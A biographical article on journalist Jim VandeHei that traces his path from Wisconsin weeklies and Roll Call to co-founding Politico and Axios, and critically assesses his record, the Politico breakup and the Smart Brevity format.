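# Jim VandeHei: political reporter, co-founder of Politico and Axios, and writer on AI

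## From Wisconsin newspapers to the founding of Politico, 1993 to 2007

Jim VandeHei is an American political reporter from Oshkosh, Wisconsin, who co-founded the Washington news companies Politico and Axios and is chief executive of Axios. Since 2025 he has written often about artificial intelligence, mostly with his Axios co-founder Mike Allen. He has degrees in journalism and political science, and he made his name by getting politicians and their aides to tell him things they had not yet made public. Readers deciding how far to trust his AI columns therefore have reason to look at how he worked as a political reporter.

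VandeHei had covered sports part-time for the Oshkosh daily before he found his first full-time journalism job in the summer of 1993, at the Brillion News, a weekly in a small Wisconsin town. According to *What Really Happened at Politico*, Luke Mullins's 2016 Washingtonian article on the company's break-up, VandeHei was phoning every newspaper in Wisconsin for work. The Brillion paper's only editor, who also wrote the stories, took the photographs and chose the headlines, was threatening to quit unless he got the summer off. The owner, Zane Zander, gave VandeHei the whole paper to run, along with a car and a lake cottage. VandeHei covered school-board meetings, ribbon-cuttings and little-league games, and told Mullins that writing about local politicians left him fascinated by "how people get, use, and abuse power."

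VandeHei moved to Washington in 1995, according to the biography in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Pulitzer Prize Board elects new member, Jim VandeHei, co-founder of Politico* (2009). His first job there was at New Fuels Report, a weekly newsletter about the alternative fuels industry. In 1996 he moved to Inside the New Congress, a weekly newsletter about the House and the Senate, and in 1997 he joined Roll Call.

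### Roll Call and the two stories of 1998

Roll Call is a newspaper about Congress, written largely for the people who work there. Its readership was small, but corporations and lobbying groups paid well to advertise to it. Its reporters depended on members of Congress and their staff, and after Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, the most useful staff to know were Republican. Juliet Eilperin, a Roll Call colleague who later joined The Washington Post, told Mullins that VandeHei talked openly about his Christian faith and conservative upbringing, and that this helped him build relationships with prominent Republicans and their aides that a "stereotypical Ivy League liberal" journalist might have found harder to build. He also played poker with Republican staffers.

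Mullins credits him with two national stories from this period, both from 1998. The evidence for them is uneven.

One was that House Republicans were using a secret fund to explore impeaching President Bill Clinton. Early that year the special prosecutor Kenneth Starr was investigating Clinton's Arkansas land dealings and the accusation that Clinton had tried to cover up an affair with a former White House intern. Starr had not yet sent Congress any evidence, but House Speaker Newt Gingrich and Henry Hyde, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, said they were considering a task force to review his material before he formally delivered it. CBS News' *Congress Whispers The 'I' Word* reported that Democrats called this premature. House Republicans then approved $1.3 million for the Judiciary Committee to prepare for a possible impeachment inquiry, and another $1.8 million towards a separate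 investigation of campaign finance. In *GOP OKs Impeachment Money*, an Associated Press report carried by CBS News, the Democrat Steny Hoyer called the money part of a "coordinated effort to harass" the White House.

It is less clear how the "secret fund" fits into this. Since 1997 the House had kept a reserve for committees' unexpected expenses, and the parties had at times fought over its use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Funding Resolutions and Processes, 106th Congress*. Roll Call may have been writing about that reserve. If so, the fund was hardly secret once Republicans had approved the spending over Democrats' objections. Neither of the two news reports from 1998 mentions Roll Call, and the credit to VandeHei for this story comes from Mullins, who wrote eighteen years later.

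The evidence for the other story is much stronger. Gingrich announced on 7 November 1998 that he would resign, and on 18 November House Republicans chose Bob Livingston of Louisiana, who was unopposed, to succeed him in January. Larry Flynt, the publisher of the pornographic magazine Hustler, had offered a reward to women who could prove they had had sex with members of Congress.

On Thursday 17 December, the eve of the House debate on impeaching Clinton, Livingston told a closed meeting of House Republicans that he had "on occasion strayed" from his marriage. His colleagues gave him a standing ovation, and his spokesman said he would not resign. CBS News' *A Revelation From Livingston* reported that Roll Call's website was the first to disclose his statement, and Deseret News' *House Speaker-elect Livingston admits to extramarital affairs* (1998) also credited Roll Call with the first disclosure.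 Joe Carroll wrote in the Irish Times' *New Speaker admits extra-marital affairs* that Livingston admitted the affairs after Roll Call revealed them.

Livingston gave up the speakership two days later, on 19 December. During the impeachment debate, he called on Clinton to resign and then said that he could not do the job "under current circumstances", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Abandonment of Speakership Stuns Capitol*. CBS News reported that he also told the House he would leave his seat. Mullins's summary, in which VandeHei broke the news that Livingston was ending his bid for speaker, therefore combines two events. Roll Call broke the news of the admission, but Livingston announced his withdrawal himself in public, surprising his colleagues.

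Reason's *Dennis Hastert Sits On A Throne Of Lies* reprinted a later account of how the admission came out, by Allan MacDonell, an editor at Hustler. He recalled that the magazine "had nothing on Livingston" beyond a telephone number for a supposed girlfriend, who cursed at them and hung up. About a day later a Roll Call reporter, whom MacDonell did not name, called to say he had heard that Hustler was working on something. MacDonell refused to discuss it, and the reporter said he was running the story. In 1998, however, Flynt had told the Associated Press that Hustler had found four women. If MacDonell is right, the reporter treated a non-denial from a magazine with an interest in bluffing as enough to go ahead. But Roll Call did have Livingston's own statement, so the story was true whatever Hustler had in its files.

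### From the Journal to the Post

The Wall Street Journal hired VandeHei in 1999 to cover Congress and made him a White House correspondent in 2000. Published accounts disagree about when he left for The Washington Post. The profile in Virginia Business' *Media 2023* (2023) has him at the Journal from 2000 to 2003, which starts his time there a year late. The Pulitzer board's biography gives 2002 as the year he left, as do Mullins and Editor & Publisher's *Politico executive editor elected to Pulitzer board*, though the last was reporting the board's announcement and may have repeated its date. The safer date is 2002 because it fits the rest of the Pulitzer chronology, in which he covered George W. Bush's first year in office for the Journal, then reported on Congress for the Post before turning to the 2004 presidential race.

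At the Post, VandeHei covered John Kerry's campaign and then the White House in the first year of Bush's second term. By then he appeared regularly on television. Around 2004, Joe Dill, his first editor in Oshkosh, saw the former high-school sports reporter introduced on CNN as a Post political correspondent. VandeHei's political editor was John Harris, who had spent his whole career at the paper.

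### Project X

In 2006 VandeHei was having regular lunches with other reporters, including Harris, Mike Allen, then at Time magazine, and Chris Cillizza of the Post. They kept coming back to the subject of the web, as VandeHei described at a Harvard conference in October 2011, in a transcript from the university's Shorenstein Center (2012), which studies media and politics. The Post ran its website from Virginia and its newspaper from Washington, as separate institutions. VandeHei said far more people were reading his stories online than in print, yet everyone in the newsroom cared about the front page of the paper. He said the stories that spread furthest online were often scoops or unusual analysis rather than the ones on the front page.

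This led VandeHei to a business idea he called Project X. He thought well-known political reporters were "grossly underpaid" for the attention they attracted. Someone could hire six or seven of the best at a premium, publish them on the web, put them on cable television and quickly influence political news without spending very much. An early recruit told Mullins that VandeHei meant to divide the company's equity among himself, his co-founder and every reporter and editor they hired. The stock was meant to lure established people out of secure jobs, and it would pay off when the company was sold. VandeHei said he hoped Google would buy it.

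VandeHei did not have the money, but Robert Allbritton did. Allbritton was the heir to a family business that owned television stations and had until 2005 controlled Riggs Bank, which pleaded guilty to breaking an anti-money-laundering law. He wanted a new venture that would restore the family's name. Regulations barred him, as an owner of television stations, from running a general-interest newspaper, so he settled on a specialist one. He looked at buying The Hill, Roll Call's rival, then decided to start his own paper, the Capitol Leader. He hired a former editor of The Hill and brought on 50 employees, but lost confidence in the paper shortly before the launch. He explained in Wesleyan Magazine's *The Race to Cover Politics* (2008) that advertisers might pay, but the paper would be competing with two established publications for the same small group of readers. A media consultant, David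 Bass, told VandeHei that Allbritton was open to changing the plan.

### The Post's counteroffer

On 10 November 2006 Harris told Philip Bennett, the Post's managing editor, that he was thinking of leaving to start a publication. *The Post Counteroffers*, part of a Columbia University teaching case for journalism students, covers the next ten days. Bennett and the executive editor, Leonard Downie, had been about to talk to Harris about the 2008 election, for which they planned to add staff to the website. During the week of 13 November they and Donald Graham, whose family controlled the Post, tried to keep Harris and VandeHei. They offered to hire the reporters the two men wanted to recruit, and to give the pair substantial autonomy in running the website's political coverage. In the Economic Club of Washington, D.C.'s *Executive Conversation* (2022), Allbritton remembered Graham's offer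 as "a publication within a publication".

Two political news sites, PoliticsNow and AllPolitics, had started during the 1996 presidential campaign and, according to the case study, did not last beyond it, although CNN was still publishing stories under the AllPolitics name in December 1998. Downie also warned that such ventures made a splash and earned money during a campaign, and asked what would happen afterward to the people who had left good jobs for them. He pointed out too that Allbritton's Washington television station was struggling in the ratings.

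VandeHei thought the offer didn't address the problem, which was the kind of institution the Post was. He called it "a newspaper that also happens to be a website". Most of its money came from print, its daily routine followed the printing of the paper, and he expected anything he and Harris built there to be secondary to the newspaper. Some years later, in a joint interview with Harris published as the Shorenstein Center's *John Harris*, he went further and said an existing institution "would have strangled the idea". He acknowledged that the Post's leaders had probably wanted to give them freedom, but doubted that they could have done so.

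Harris was much less sure. The Post's name would help them recruit, while a new site would be unknown. At the Post, they would still have jobs if traffic collapsed after the election. They also knew the people who ran the paper, especially Downie, who had brought Harris up as a writer and was now urging him to stay. They had known Allbritton for only a few weeks. On Saturday 18 November, at a coffee shop near Harris's house in Alexandria, Virginia, Harris argued against leaving so well that VandeHei went home full of doubt. VandeHei's wife, Autumn, told him he would regret passing up the chance, and made the same case to the Harrises in writing. By the end of Sunday she had persuaded both men. They announced on Monday 20 November that they were leaving, and Downie and Bennett told the staff in a memo that they had hoped the pair would lead the Post's web coverage of the election.

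Politico did not follow Downie's precedents and comfortably outlived the 2008 election. VandeHei's claim about the Post is harder to judge, because it was never tested. Most of his statements about it also date from after Politico had succeeded, when leaving looked obviously right. In the joint interview, Harris remembered colleagues at the Post who were "intrigued and enthusiastic", and said he and VandeHei might well have stayed. VandeHei does not claim to have foreseen the collapse of newspapers that followed. He told the Harvard audience that people took him and Harris for prophets when they had only been lucky in their timing.

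### Allbritton's terms

The deal VandeHei and Harris signed that November gave them a newsroom and a budget but no stock. Allbritton financed the company personally and kept full ownership. VandeHei, Harris and Allen, who joined soon after, received phantom shares, a contractual right to a percentage of the company's value if set conditions were met. Mullins put each man's percentage in the low single digits. A hypothetical 2 per cent holding would pay $2 million if the company was worth $100 million when the conditions were met.

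This was far from Project X, probably because of what each side brought to the deal. VandeHei's plan had assumed that the journalists would create and own a company together, and it had no backer yet. Allbritton was supplying all the money, and the two reporters were coming in to remake a company he already had, with a staff and a launch date. They had some leverage because he no longer believed in the Capitol Leader as it stood. But their alternative was the Post, which in Columbia's account was offering colleagues and autonomy, with no mention of ownership, so even phantom shares were a gain by comparison.

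Project X was meant to end in a sale that would enrich everyone who worked there, but under the 2006 contract only Allbritton, the owner, could decide to sell. That became a grievance well before VandeHei left Politico in 2016, and he told people then that every employee of his next company would get stock.

Allbritton's funding also required them to print a newspaper alongside the website. VandeHei had just left the Post because he thought print would hold the web back, but the print edition earned the new company most of its money in the first few years, about 80 per cent by his estimate. He and Harris had two months to prepare. *Risky Business*, Kathleen Gilsinan's Columbia case, lists law, personnel, technology and marketing among the subjects they found they knew too little about. They also had to persuade prominent reporters to leave secure jobs without the equity VandeHei had planned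 to offer them. Cillizza stayed at the Post. Autumn VandeHei suggested the name Politico. The site and the paper launched on 23 January 2007 with a staff of about 60, some 40 of them in the newsroom.

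## Running Politico and leaving it, 2007 to 2016

VandeHei and Harris wanted Politico to publish before its rivals had started work. In their Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen recalled in January 2026 that most reporters in 2007 began their day at about ten, while most people did most of their reading earlier. They called the aim "winning the morning". Gabriel Sherman reported in *The Scoop Factory*, his 2009 profile of the company for The New Republic, that VandeHei sometimes e-mailed staff at 5:30 a.m. and that reporters were posting items by eight. Politico's reporters also posted far more often than newspaper reporters did. When John McCain announced his presidential campaign in 2007, Jonathan Martin wrote five items about it, including one on the rain, according to a 2015 feature in the Columbia Journalism Review.

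Politico also worked hard to get its stories noticed. Sherman traced the spread of one from January 2009. President Obama had dropped in on the White House press corps to say hello, and Martin questioned him about a former lobbyist he had nominated to a senior Pentagon job. Obama was annoyed, and within an hour Politico had a story about his irritation. The Huffington Post and the Drudge Report, a page of links with a large conservative readership, picked it up within a few hours. The radio host Rush Limbaugh used it the next morning, and by the end of that day it had reached CNN and Fox News. Politico employed three publicists to send links to bloggers and television producers. By late 2011 its journalists were making about 400 television and radio appearances a month, according to *Politico, Act II* (Enda, 2011), a feature in the American Journalism Review.

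A former executive told Mullins, in Washingtonian, that VandeHei and Allen had learned some of this from Andrew Breitbart, a right-wing provocateur who helped edit Drudge. They visited him at home in California and watched him run the site from his basement. He showed them how to find the sentence or figure in an article that would excite readers on the left or the right, and they sent it to whichever site it suited.

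Politico used its reporters as part of its marketing. It paid a premium for well-known names, as VandeHei had planned for Project X, but without the stock that plan had included. Its top writers had blogs under their own names and were rumoured to earn $150,000 to $250,000. In June 2007 the best known of them, Allen, started Playbook, an early-morning newsletter that mixed his own reporting with other papers' stories, gossip and birthday greetings to political aides. He laid it out to be read on a BlackBerry, the phone most of Washington then carried. By 2011 it went to 75,000 people, and Politico had added similar newsletters on energy, defence, lobbying and Congress.

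Politico's website averaged about 3.1 million visitors a month in 2008, and only 11 American newspaper sites had more, according to Nielsen figures that CJR cited. Politico's own count for that year was 6 million, but Nielsen's figure is better for comparing it with other sites. In December 2009 VandeHei joined the Pulitzer Prize board as its first member from a mainly online news organisation, according to The Pulitzer Prizes.

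### Advertisers, then subscribers

Politico became famous through its website, which it funded with advertising in its free newspaper. According to the Shorenstein Center transcript, VandeHei explained at Harvard in October 2011 that a company such as Coca-Cola advertised in Politico to influence legislation or what people in government thought of it, not to sell drinks. Politico could offer such companies an audience of officials, congressional staff and lobbyists. A full-page colour advertisement cost $11,000, compared with more than $100,000 in The New York Times. In early 2009 Allbritton told Sherman that the year's profit might run into the millions, but it came to $900,000, on revenue of $18.6 million.

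VandeHei worried about depending on print advertising, and he and his closest colleagues added live events and then Politico Pro, a subscription service on policy. Politico announced Pro in November 2010 (Politico, 2010) and launched it in February 2011, although some accounts give 2010 as its starting year. Pro covered energy, technology and health care for people who worked in those fields. *Jim VandeHei Talks Politico Pro* (Meares, 2010) gave the price as $2,495 a year for an organisation's first subscriber to one subject and $1,000 for each further subscriber.

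By 2015 Pro covered 14 subjects with about 100 journalists, and most subscriptions cost between $10,000 and $300,000. One Environmental Protection Agency office paid $14,985 for 15 people to read seven of the subjects. Politico's chief revenue officer, Roy Schwartz, told CJR that 93 per cent of subscriptions were renewed and that Pro brought in about 40 per cent of revenue. Advertising still supplied about half. As much as 90 per cent of what Pro's reporters wrote never appeared on the free site, which frustrated some of them.

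Politico was privately owned and did not publish its accounts, so its growth has to be estimated. Allbritton told staff in January 2016 that revenue had risen roughly sevenfold since 2008. CJR's *What a major leadership change means for Politico's global ambitions* (2016) used that multiple and the $11.4 million in revenue from the company's 2008 filings to estimate revenue at about $80 million a year. Politico had more than 450 employees in 2015.

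Politico's leaders also talked about readership differently once they had Politico Pro. CJR's *Politico Junkies* (2009) printed part of an internal memo from July 2008 that told reporters to ask whether a story would be among the "most e-mailed". Seven years later, when Politico had more than 1,800 subscriptions to rely on, VandeHei said that a publisher who pursued traffic was "making a deal with the devil".

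### Trivia, spin and two stories

Politico's best-known stories of the 2008 campaign reported that McCain could not say how many houses he owned and that the Republican Party had spent $150,000 on clothes for his running mate, Sarah Palin. Bill Keller, the executive editor of The New York Times, told Sherman he could not have said who broke either story. Mark Salter, a former McCain aide, said in a remark reprinted by CJR that Politico embodied "the trivialization of news". Massie, writing in the Spectator, thought it odd to treat a newspaper as vulgar for wanting to print things people didn't know. VandeHei conceded at Harvard that some of these scoops were "trivial". He also pointed out that his reporter had found the Palin spending in campaign filings, so at least that story did not come from a press aide.

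Mullins made a more serious charge, that congressional press aides learned to hand Politico unpublished material, which it rushed out as an "EXCLUSIVE" with little regard for whether it was news. He gave no example or source. The nearest support from a named critic comes from Erik Wemple, a Washington Post media blogger who had edited another Allbritton site. He told Enda that Politico sometimes published one source's version before it was fully checked or balanced, though the other side did come out later. The complaint is plausible, given how much Politico valued being first, but nobody seems to have counted how many of the exclusives were spin.

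The evidence is better on whether speed made Politico inaccurate. On 22 March 2007 John Edwards, who was running for the Democratic presidential nomination, was due to speak about the return of his wife's cancer. At 11:06 a.m., less than an hour before the speech, Politico's Ben Smith posted that Edwards was suspending his campaign. Smith had one anonymous source, whom he had known for years. CBS News, a partner of Politico, sent out the report as a news alert at 11:43, according to CBS News' *Don't Believe The Hype*. Edwards then announced that he was staying in the race.

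Smith apologised the same day, and VandeHei went on Hugh Hewitt's radio programme to explain. "We got it wrong," he said, in a transcript that Hewitt (2007) published as *Politico's Jim VandeHei on how they covered the Edwards story today*. He said Smith should have had a second source, or at least made it much clearer that he had only one. Hewitt was more forgiving and argued that the post could not have affected Edwards's decision. But it had misled many people, because MSNBC, Reuters and CNN had all used it, giving Politico the kind of attention it worked hard to attract. If Smith's source had been right, Politico would have beaten Edwards's own announcement by less than an hour. Politico took a similar risk in January 2008, when it reported that Fred Thompson would drop out of the Republican race, but he stayed in for nearly three more weeks.

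In the second week of October 2011, Martin got a tip that Herman Cain, then a leading Republican presidential candidate, had faced accusations of sexual harassment when he ran the National Restaurant Association. Martin could not confirm it well enough to publish, so the editors assigned three more reporters, and the four carried out dozens of interviews. They put the allegations to Cain's campaign on 20 October. On the night of 29 October, the editors considered posting the story the next morning because they feared losing it, but decided to wait until Martin had confronted Cain in person. Martin did so outside a television studio on 30 October, and Politico published that night, reporting that at least two women had accused Cain.

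Harris offered this to Enda as proof that Politico put being right ahead of being first. It shows that the newsroom could be patient with a serious accusation, even at the risk of losing the story, but it is weaker evidence about routine work because the editors chose the example and supplied the account. Two years later, in The New Republic's *What Part of 'Politico' Do You Not Understand?*, Harris said that Politico was "not currently well organized" for stories that took weeks or months. VandeHei's view of speed was changing too. At Harvard, two weeks before the Cain story appeared, he said that everyone now worked as fast as Politico and that deeper reporting would be the way to stand out.

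### VandeHei and Allen's verdict in 2026

In the 2013 interview, Isaac Chotiner asked VandeHei whether covering outrageous politicians encouraged them. VandeHei said "No doubt", but argued, three years before Donald Trump won the presidency, that voters had corrected the problem by rejecting people such as Cain and Palin.

By January 2026 VandeHei was much less comfortable with the effects of this kind of coverage. Under the heading "political porn", he and Allen wrote that Politico had "helped create a monster: politics as entertainment", though they said they had not intended this. But they also said they had ended the daily news cycle "by design", and it's hard to separate that from turning politics into entertainment when their method depended on finding items that cable television would want. They regretted that fast, specialised news had helped split the public into groups with separate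 versions of reality, but added that Politico "isn't to blame" for this. They did not address the charge about press aides and spin.

They thought their proudest legacy might be persuading journalists to see themselves as entrepreneurs. Their examples included Smith, who helped start BuzzFeed News and Semafor, and the three Politico reporters who founded Punchbowl News. They were proud of Politico and prouder of Axios, and called both "big, durable companies". Breaker (2026) reported that Politico laid off about 30 people, 3 per cent of its staff, on the day the column ran.

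### Chief executive

VandeHei moved to the business side in 2013. Allbritton had sold his family's television stations for nearly $1 billion, Politico's first chief executive had stepped down, and VandeHei wanted the job. Allbritton told Mullins he agreed partly "out of loyalty". VandeHei said that before Politico he had managed only the night shift at a pizza restaurant.

The company expanded quickly under him. It bought a New York news site, opened in New Jersey and Florida, and started Politico Europe in a joint venture with the German publisher Axel Springer. In September 2015 VandeHei and Harris told staff they wanted journalists in every state capital and every country "of consequence" by 2020. But the Washington newsroom was unstable. Rick Berke, hired from The New York Times as executive editor, resigned after 11 months over disagreements about strategy, and roughly a quarter of the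 newsroom turned over in 2014.

On 28 January 2016, four days before the Iowa caucuses, VandeHei announced that he would leave after the November election. Allen, Schwartz, chief operating officer Kim Kingsley and executive vice-president Danielle Jones were also leaving. VandeHei wrote that he wanted to start another company. He told staff that he and Allbritton had not fallen out over expansion, and Harris told CJR there was no "big strategic gap" between them. In April Harris announced that VandeHei would leave the following week, months ahead of schedule, as Brueck (2016) reported in *Half of Politico's Bigwigs Are Leaving This Year*.

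### Two accounts of the breakup

The denials did not hold up. HuffPost had already quoted an unnamed source who said Allbritton was tired of how much the executives were spending. The fullest account, which Mullins published that July, also relies on unnamed sources for most of its damaging details.

Allbritton's side argued that VandeHei could not run a company of that size. Senior managers complained to Allbritton that VandeHei, Kingsley, Schwartz and Jones were running Politico as a clique. An unnamed executive said Allbritton thought VandeHei had become "intolerant to any ideas but his own". In another remark, an unnamed executive said VandeHei liked starting projects more than running them. VandeHei had also given Allbritton a budget with several errors. On the record, Allbritton was milder. He called the errors "whoopsies" and normal for a first-year executive. Asked whether the company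 had outgrown VandeHei, he said, "I don't know, maybe."

VandeHei answered the first complaint on the record, saying that every company has a small group that decides things and that Politico's wider leadership team had 20 people. Most of the rest of his side's case comes from an unnamed former member of that team, who blamed the budget errors on figures from Allbritton's own finance staff. The former member also described Allbritton as an erratic owner who came late to meetings, played with his phone and gave executives instructions they were not to mention to VandeHei. Jim Brady, who ran TBD, a local news site that Allbritton opened in 2010 and closed within two years, partly supported this description on the record. He said Allbritton's decisions there "sometimes seemed like they came out of nowhere". TBD was a different company, but Politico's executives had watched it fail and wondered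 if the same could happen to them.

VandeHei and Allbritton's final quarrel was over selling part of Politico. VandeHei and Harris had phantom shares instead of stock, and a person familiar with the situation said this bothered them more as other digital publishers sold for large sums. In the summer of 2015 Comcast bought stakes that valued Vox at $1 billion and BuzzFeed at $1.5 billion. According to an unnamed source, Axel Springer was looking for American investments and raised the idea of buying into Politico. It never made a formal offer. VandeHei pressed Allbritton to explore a deal, and pressed harder after Axel Springer bought 88 per cent of Business Insider for $343 million that September. That price valued the whole company at about $390 million, and VandeHei thought Politico was worth far more.

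His motives are in dispute, and only unnamed people have described them. One source said he "desperately wanted" the payout a high price would bring, and that he tried to bully Allbritton by implying that the whole team would quit. The former member of the leadership team denied both claims and said VandeHei wanted capital for global growth. He could have wanted both the payout and the growth. VandeHei told a colleague that his ideal was a new company with stock for every employee, as in the Project X plan. A person familiar with the talks called VandeHei's expected price "a fantasy", and Allbritton said on the record that he didn't need the money.

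The ownership explanation has the best support because Allbritton gave it himself. "The only thing I couldn't give him was ownership," he told the staff the day after the announcement. The complaints about management may also be true, but VandeHei could have fixed a budget or widened his circle of advisers, while becoming an owner required Allbritton to give up part of the company.

### The sale to Axel Springer

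In August 2021 Allbritton sold Politico after all, to Axel Springer, the buyer VandeHei had wanted. Axel Springer did not disclose the price. Press Gazette's *Axel Springer buys Politico* (2021) cited a CNBC report that put it at around $1 billion, and later reports gave a higher figure. The deal also included the other half of Politico Europe and Protocol, a technology news site Allbritton had started in 2020. Allbritton said in the announcement that a larger company with a global presence might grow the business better than he could "as owner of a family business". VandeHei had argued much the same in 2015, when he told a colleague they could not run Politico as "a mom-and-pop shop".

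The sale shows that Axel Springer was seriously interested and that Politico could eventually sell for about this much, but not that Axel Springer would have paid the same price six years earlier. Politico had grown in the meantime. It reportedly made $113 million in 2018, and Pro was by then bringing in more than half of revenue, according to Business Insider's *As new tech startups muscle into the pricey DC subscription market*. Politico Europe had been profitable since 2019. The sale also counts against the claim by VandeHei's side that the 2015 opening was "a once-in-a-lifetime chance", since Allbritton turned it down, kept full ownership for six more years and still sold to the same company.

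## Axios, Smart Brevity and the sale to Cox

In April 2016, as he was leaving Politico, VandeHei published an essay on the "crap trap" in The Information, a subscription site about the technology industry. He argued that digital publishers had found that good journalism was expensive and hard to get people to click on, so they sought the largest possible audience with misleading headlines, lists and "exploding watermelons". Traffic rose, but every publisher was using the same tricks, and the glut of pages pushed down advertising prices. VandeHei thought publishers could escape by winning a loyal audience with better work. They would have to write "in the way readers actually want to read", and readers would have to pay.

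He was already planning such a company with Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz, who were leaving Politico with him. At a conference on 5 April, he said he did not want it to rely on advertising (The Information, *Jim VandeHei on "The Crap Trap"*, 2016).

VandeHei set out the plan on 30 November 2016 in a manifesto, reprinted by Poynter (2016), that turned the essay's complaints into rules for a product. Axios would have no banner advertisements or pop-ups. It would sum up each story so that readers could decide whether to read further, and VandeHei wrote, "Often, there's no need." Staff skilled at social media would have to stop using it to attract "traffic for traffic's sake". Half the revenue would come from subscribers, and VandeHei suggested at another conference that some subscriptions might cost more than $10,000.

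VandeHei became chief executive, Schwartz ran the business side as president, and Allen became executive editor and wrote Axios AM, a morning newsletter much like his Playbook. Lerer Hippeau Ventures, a New York venture capital firm, led a first round of $10 million. NBC News, Laurene Powell Jobs's Emerson Collective, the venture firm Greycroft Partners and the owners of Atlantic Media also invested. The newsletters began on 9 January 2017, and Nieman Lab's *Axios launches newsletters, gearing up toward a full-fledged site* (2017) gave the website's launch date as 18 January, two days before Donald Trump's inauguration.

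Axios started by selling native advertising, which is written and laid out like the items around it. According to CJR's *Axios aims to speak the language of the swamp* (2017), BP and Walmart were among the first buyers, in deals that Schwartz said started in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The founders expected to add a paid service for industry and political insiders that year. But in August 2022 Axios described its professional subscription, Axios Pro, as recently launched, and said most of its revenue came from advertising by big companies. By 2024 Axios Pro started at $599 a year.

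Axios therefore stayed out of the crap trap without relying mainly on payments from readers. It could do so because, as with Politico's free newspaper, companies would pay a lot to reach a small number of influential people. Newsletters suited this well, and according to NPR's report on the sale, carried by Michigan Public as *Axios agrees to sell to Cox for $525 million in cash*, they had brought in more than half of revenue in recent years. VandeHei's essay had not mentioned newsletters, and had said that his new company's focus was "only on mobile, social and whatever else is next".

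### How Smart Brevity works

Smart Brevity is Axios's trademarked format for short news items. The writer first identifies the one new fact, then gives it a short headline and a one-sentence lead. A sentence labelled "Why it matters" comes next. Supporting facts follow as bullet points, often under another label such as "By the numbers", and the item may end with "Go deeper" and a link. Allen calls the labels "Axioms", according to BuzzFeed News' *Be Smart*. Axios states the newsletter's length at the top. In *Single-payer shock poll*, Allen (2026) listed 1,492 words and a reading time of five and a half minutes, which assumes a speed of about 270 words a minute.

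Here is an invented news paragraph of 121 words:

The city council voted 5–4 on Tuesday night to close the Elm Street bus depot in June, which the transit director expects to save $2 million a year. That figure assumes diesel prices hold steady and most of the depot's 60 mechanics accept transfers to a site nine miles away. Their union doubts they will. Two of the five members who voted for closure said they did so reluctantly, because the state had threatened to withhold a grant if the city missed its budget target. Riders on the east side may wait longer for early buses, although the city has not studied how much longer. The council rejected a proposal to wait a year for such a study.

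In Smart Brevity it might become:

> **Elm Street bus depot to close**
>
> The city will shut its Elm Street bus depot in June after a 5–4 council vote.
>
> **Why it matters:** The move will save $2 million a year, but east-side riders could wait longer for early buses.
>
> - The depot's 60 mechanics can transfer to a site nine miles away.
> - The state had threatened to withhold a grant if the city missed its budget target.
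>
> **Go deeper:** Read the transit director's savings estimate.

This version has 77 words and would save a reader about ten seconds. It also tells riders about the longer waits much sooner. But it presents the $2 million estimate as a fact, leaving out both assumptions behind it and the union's doubts about one of them. It also omits that two members, either of whom could have changed the result, voted yes reluctantly, and that the council refused to wait for a study of the delays. An editor could restore any of these in another bullet, but the format makes them easy to leave out because qualifications rarely look like the one new thing.

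For example, the top item in one edition of Allen's newsletter began with the finding that supporters of Medicare for All, a plan for government health insurance, outnumbered opponents by nearly two to one. That was accurate, but the full figures, given further down, were 43 per cent for, 24 per cent against and 32 per cent unsure. Someone who read only the first sentence could easily have thought that most Americans supported the plan. According to the "Why it matters" sentence, the findings suggested a path for swing-state candidates, although the poll was national.

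### The case for the format and against it

VandeHei, Allen and Schwartz made their case for shorter writing in a book, *Smart Brevity* (2022). VandeHei repeated much of it in a podcast interview, Fortune's *Why the cofounder and CEO of Axios says focusing on 'smart brevity'* (2024). At Politico he had noticed that readers, including people who paid a premium, often read only the first couple of paragraphs of a story. Professionals also needed to follow more subjects than before, so he wanted to cover each as efficiently as possible. He called the format "handcuffs on reporters", who would otherwise write for themselves. He thought 95 per cent of what people read should be very short, that there was still a place for books and long magazine articles if they were worth the time they take, and that "almost everything in the middle should die."

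In support, VandeHei said that hundreds of readers had written in the first months to thank Axios for saving them time, that book publishers knew from e-book data that few buyers finish a book, and that *Smart Brevity* had sold 200,000 copies. This is decent evidence that people skim long texts and that many like short ones, but it doesn't show that they understand or remember more from the short ones. Testing that would require giving the same news to two groups of readers, in long form to one and short form to the other, and questioning them afterwards, and VandeHei did not cite such a test.

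Much of the published criticism is about both what Axios chooses to report and how briefly it reports it. The New Republic's *Axios is a distillation of political journalism's worst instincts*, from 2018, called its work the same "scoop-obsessed, insider-y journalism" that the founders had practised at Politico, "just briefer". The article discussed a clip in which Trump described a plan to Axios's reporter Jonathan Swan, who hardly challenged him. It accepted that Axios was not trading favourable coverage for scoops, but complained that Axios cared more about getting the scoop than explaining it, despite all the labels promising context. This was a milder charge than the one Mullins made against Politico.

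That is a fair description of the 2018 clip, but Swan's later work is a reason not to apply it to everything Axios did. His interview with Trump for Axios's HBO series won an Emmy in 2021. It was a television interview in which Swan had time to press Trump on his answers, so its success is little evidence in favour of bullet points.

VandeHei also used the format for his next book, *Just the Good Stuff* (2024), which collects lessons from his career in short chapters. Its proceeds go to a foundation that helps young people pay for college or vocational training. In an interview with Fortune about the book, he was franker about his early record as a manager than he had been when he left Politico. He said he had first hired people like himself, "an asylum of maniacs", and had realised that he could not replace 40 per cent of his staff every year. Allbritton's side had made a similar complaint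 in 2016.

The National Press Club gave VandeHei an award in 2024. That December, in Axios' *Why reporting matters*, he answered angry emails about a speech he had given. He said Axios was "very much not the legacy media" and that journalists too often write for each other or for awards committees.

### What Cox bought

In 2021, while looking for a buyer, VandeHei and his partners discussed a merger with The Athletic, a sports site, and held talks with Axel Springer, which bought Politico instead. On 7 August 2022 they agreed to sell Axios to Cox Enterprises, a family-owned company in Atlanta that had already invested in it. Cox's businesses included broadband, the car-sales site Autotrader and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

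The sale to Cox valued the whole of Axios at $525 million, though news reports commonly gave that figure as the price Cox paid. The Washington Post's *Axios, valued at $525 million, to be sold to Cox Enterprises* (2022) reported that Cox would own 70 per cent and that the companies had not announced what it paid. A 70 per cent stake would be worth about $368 million at that valuation, but Cox already held a minority stake, so it may have paid less. It also agreed to invest $25 million in the news business.

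The Post wrote on 8 August that Cox had acquired control of Axios. Axios said the same day that the deal still needed regulatory approval and should close within a few weeks. The companies completed it in September.

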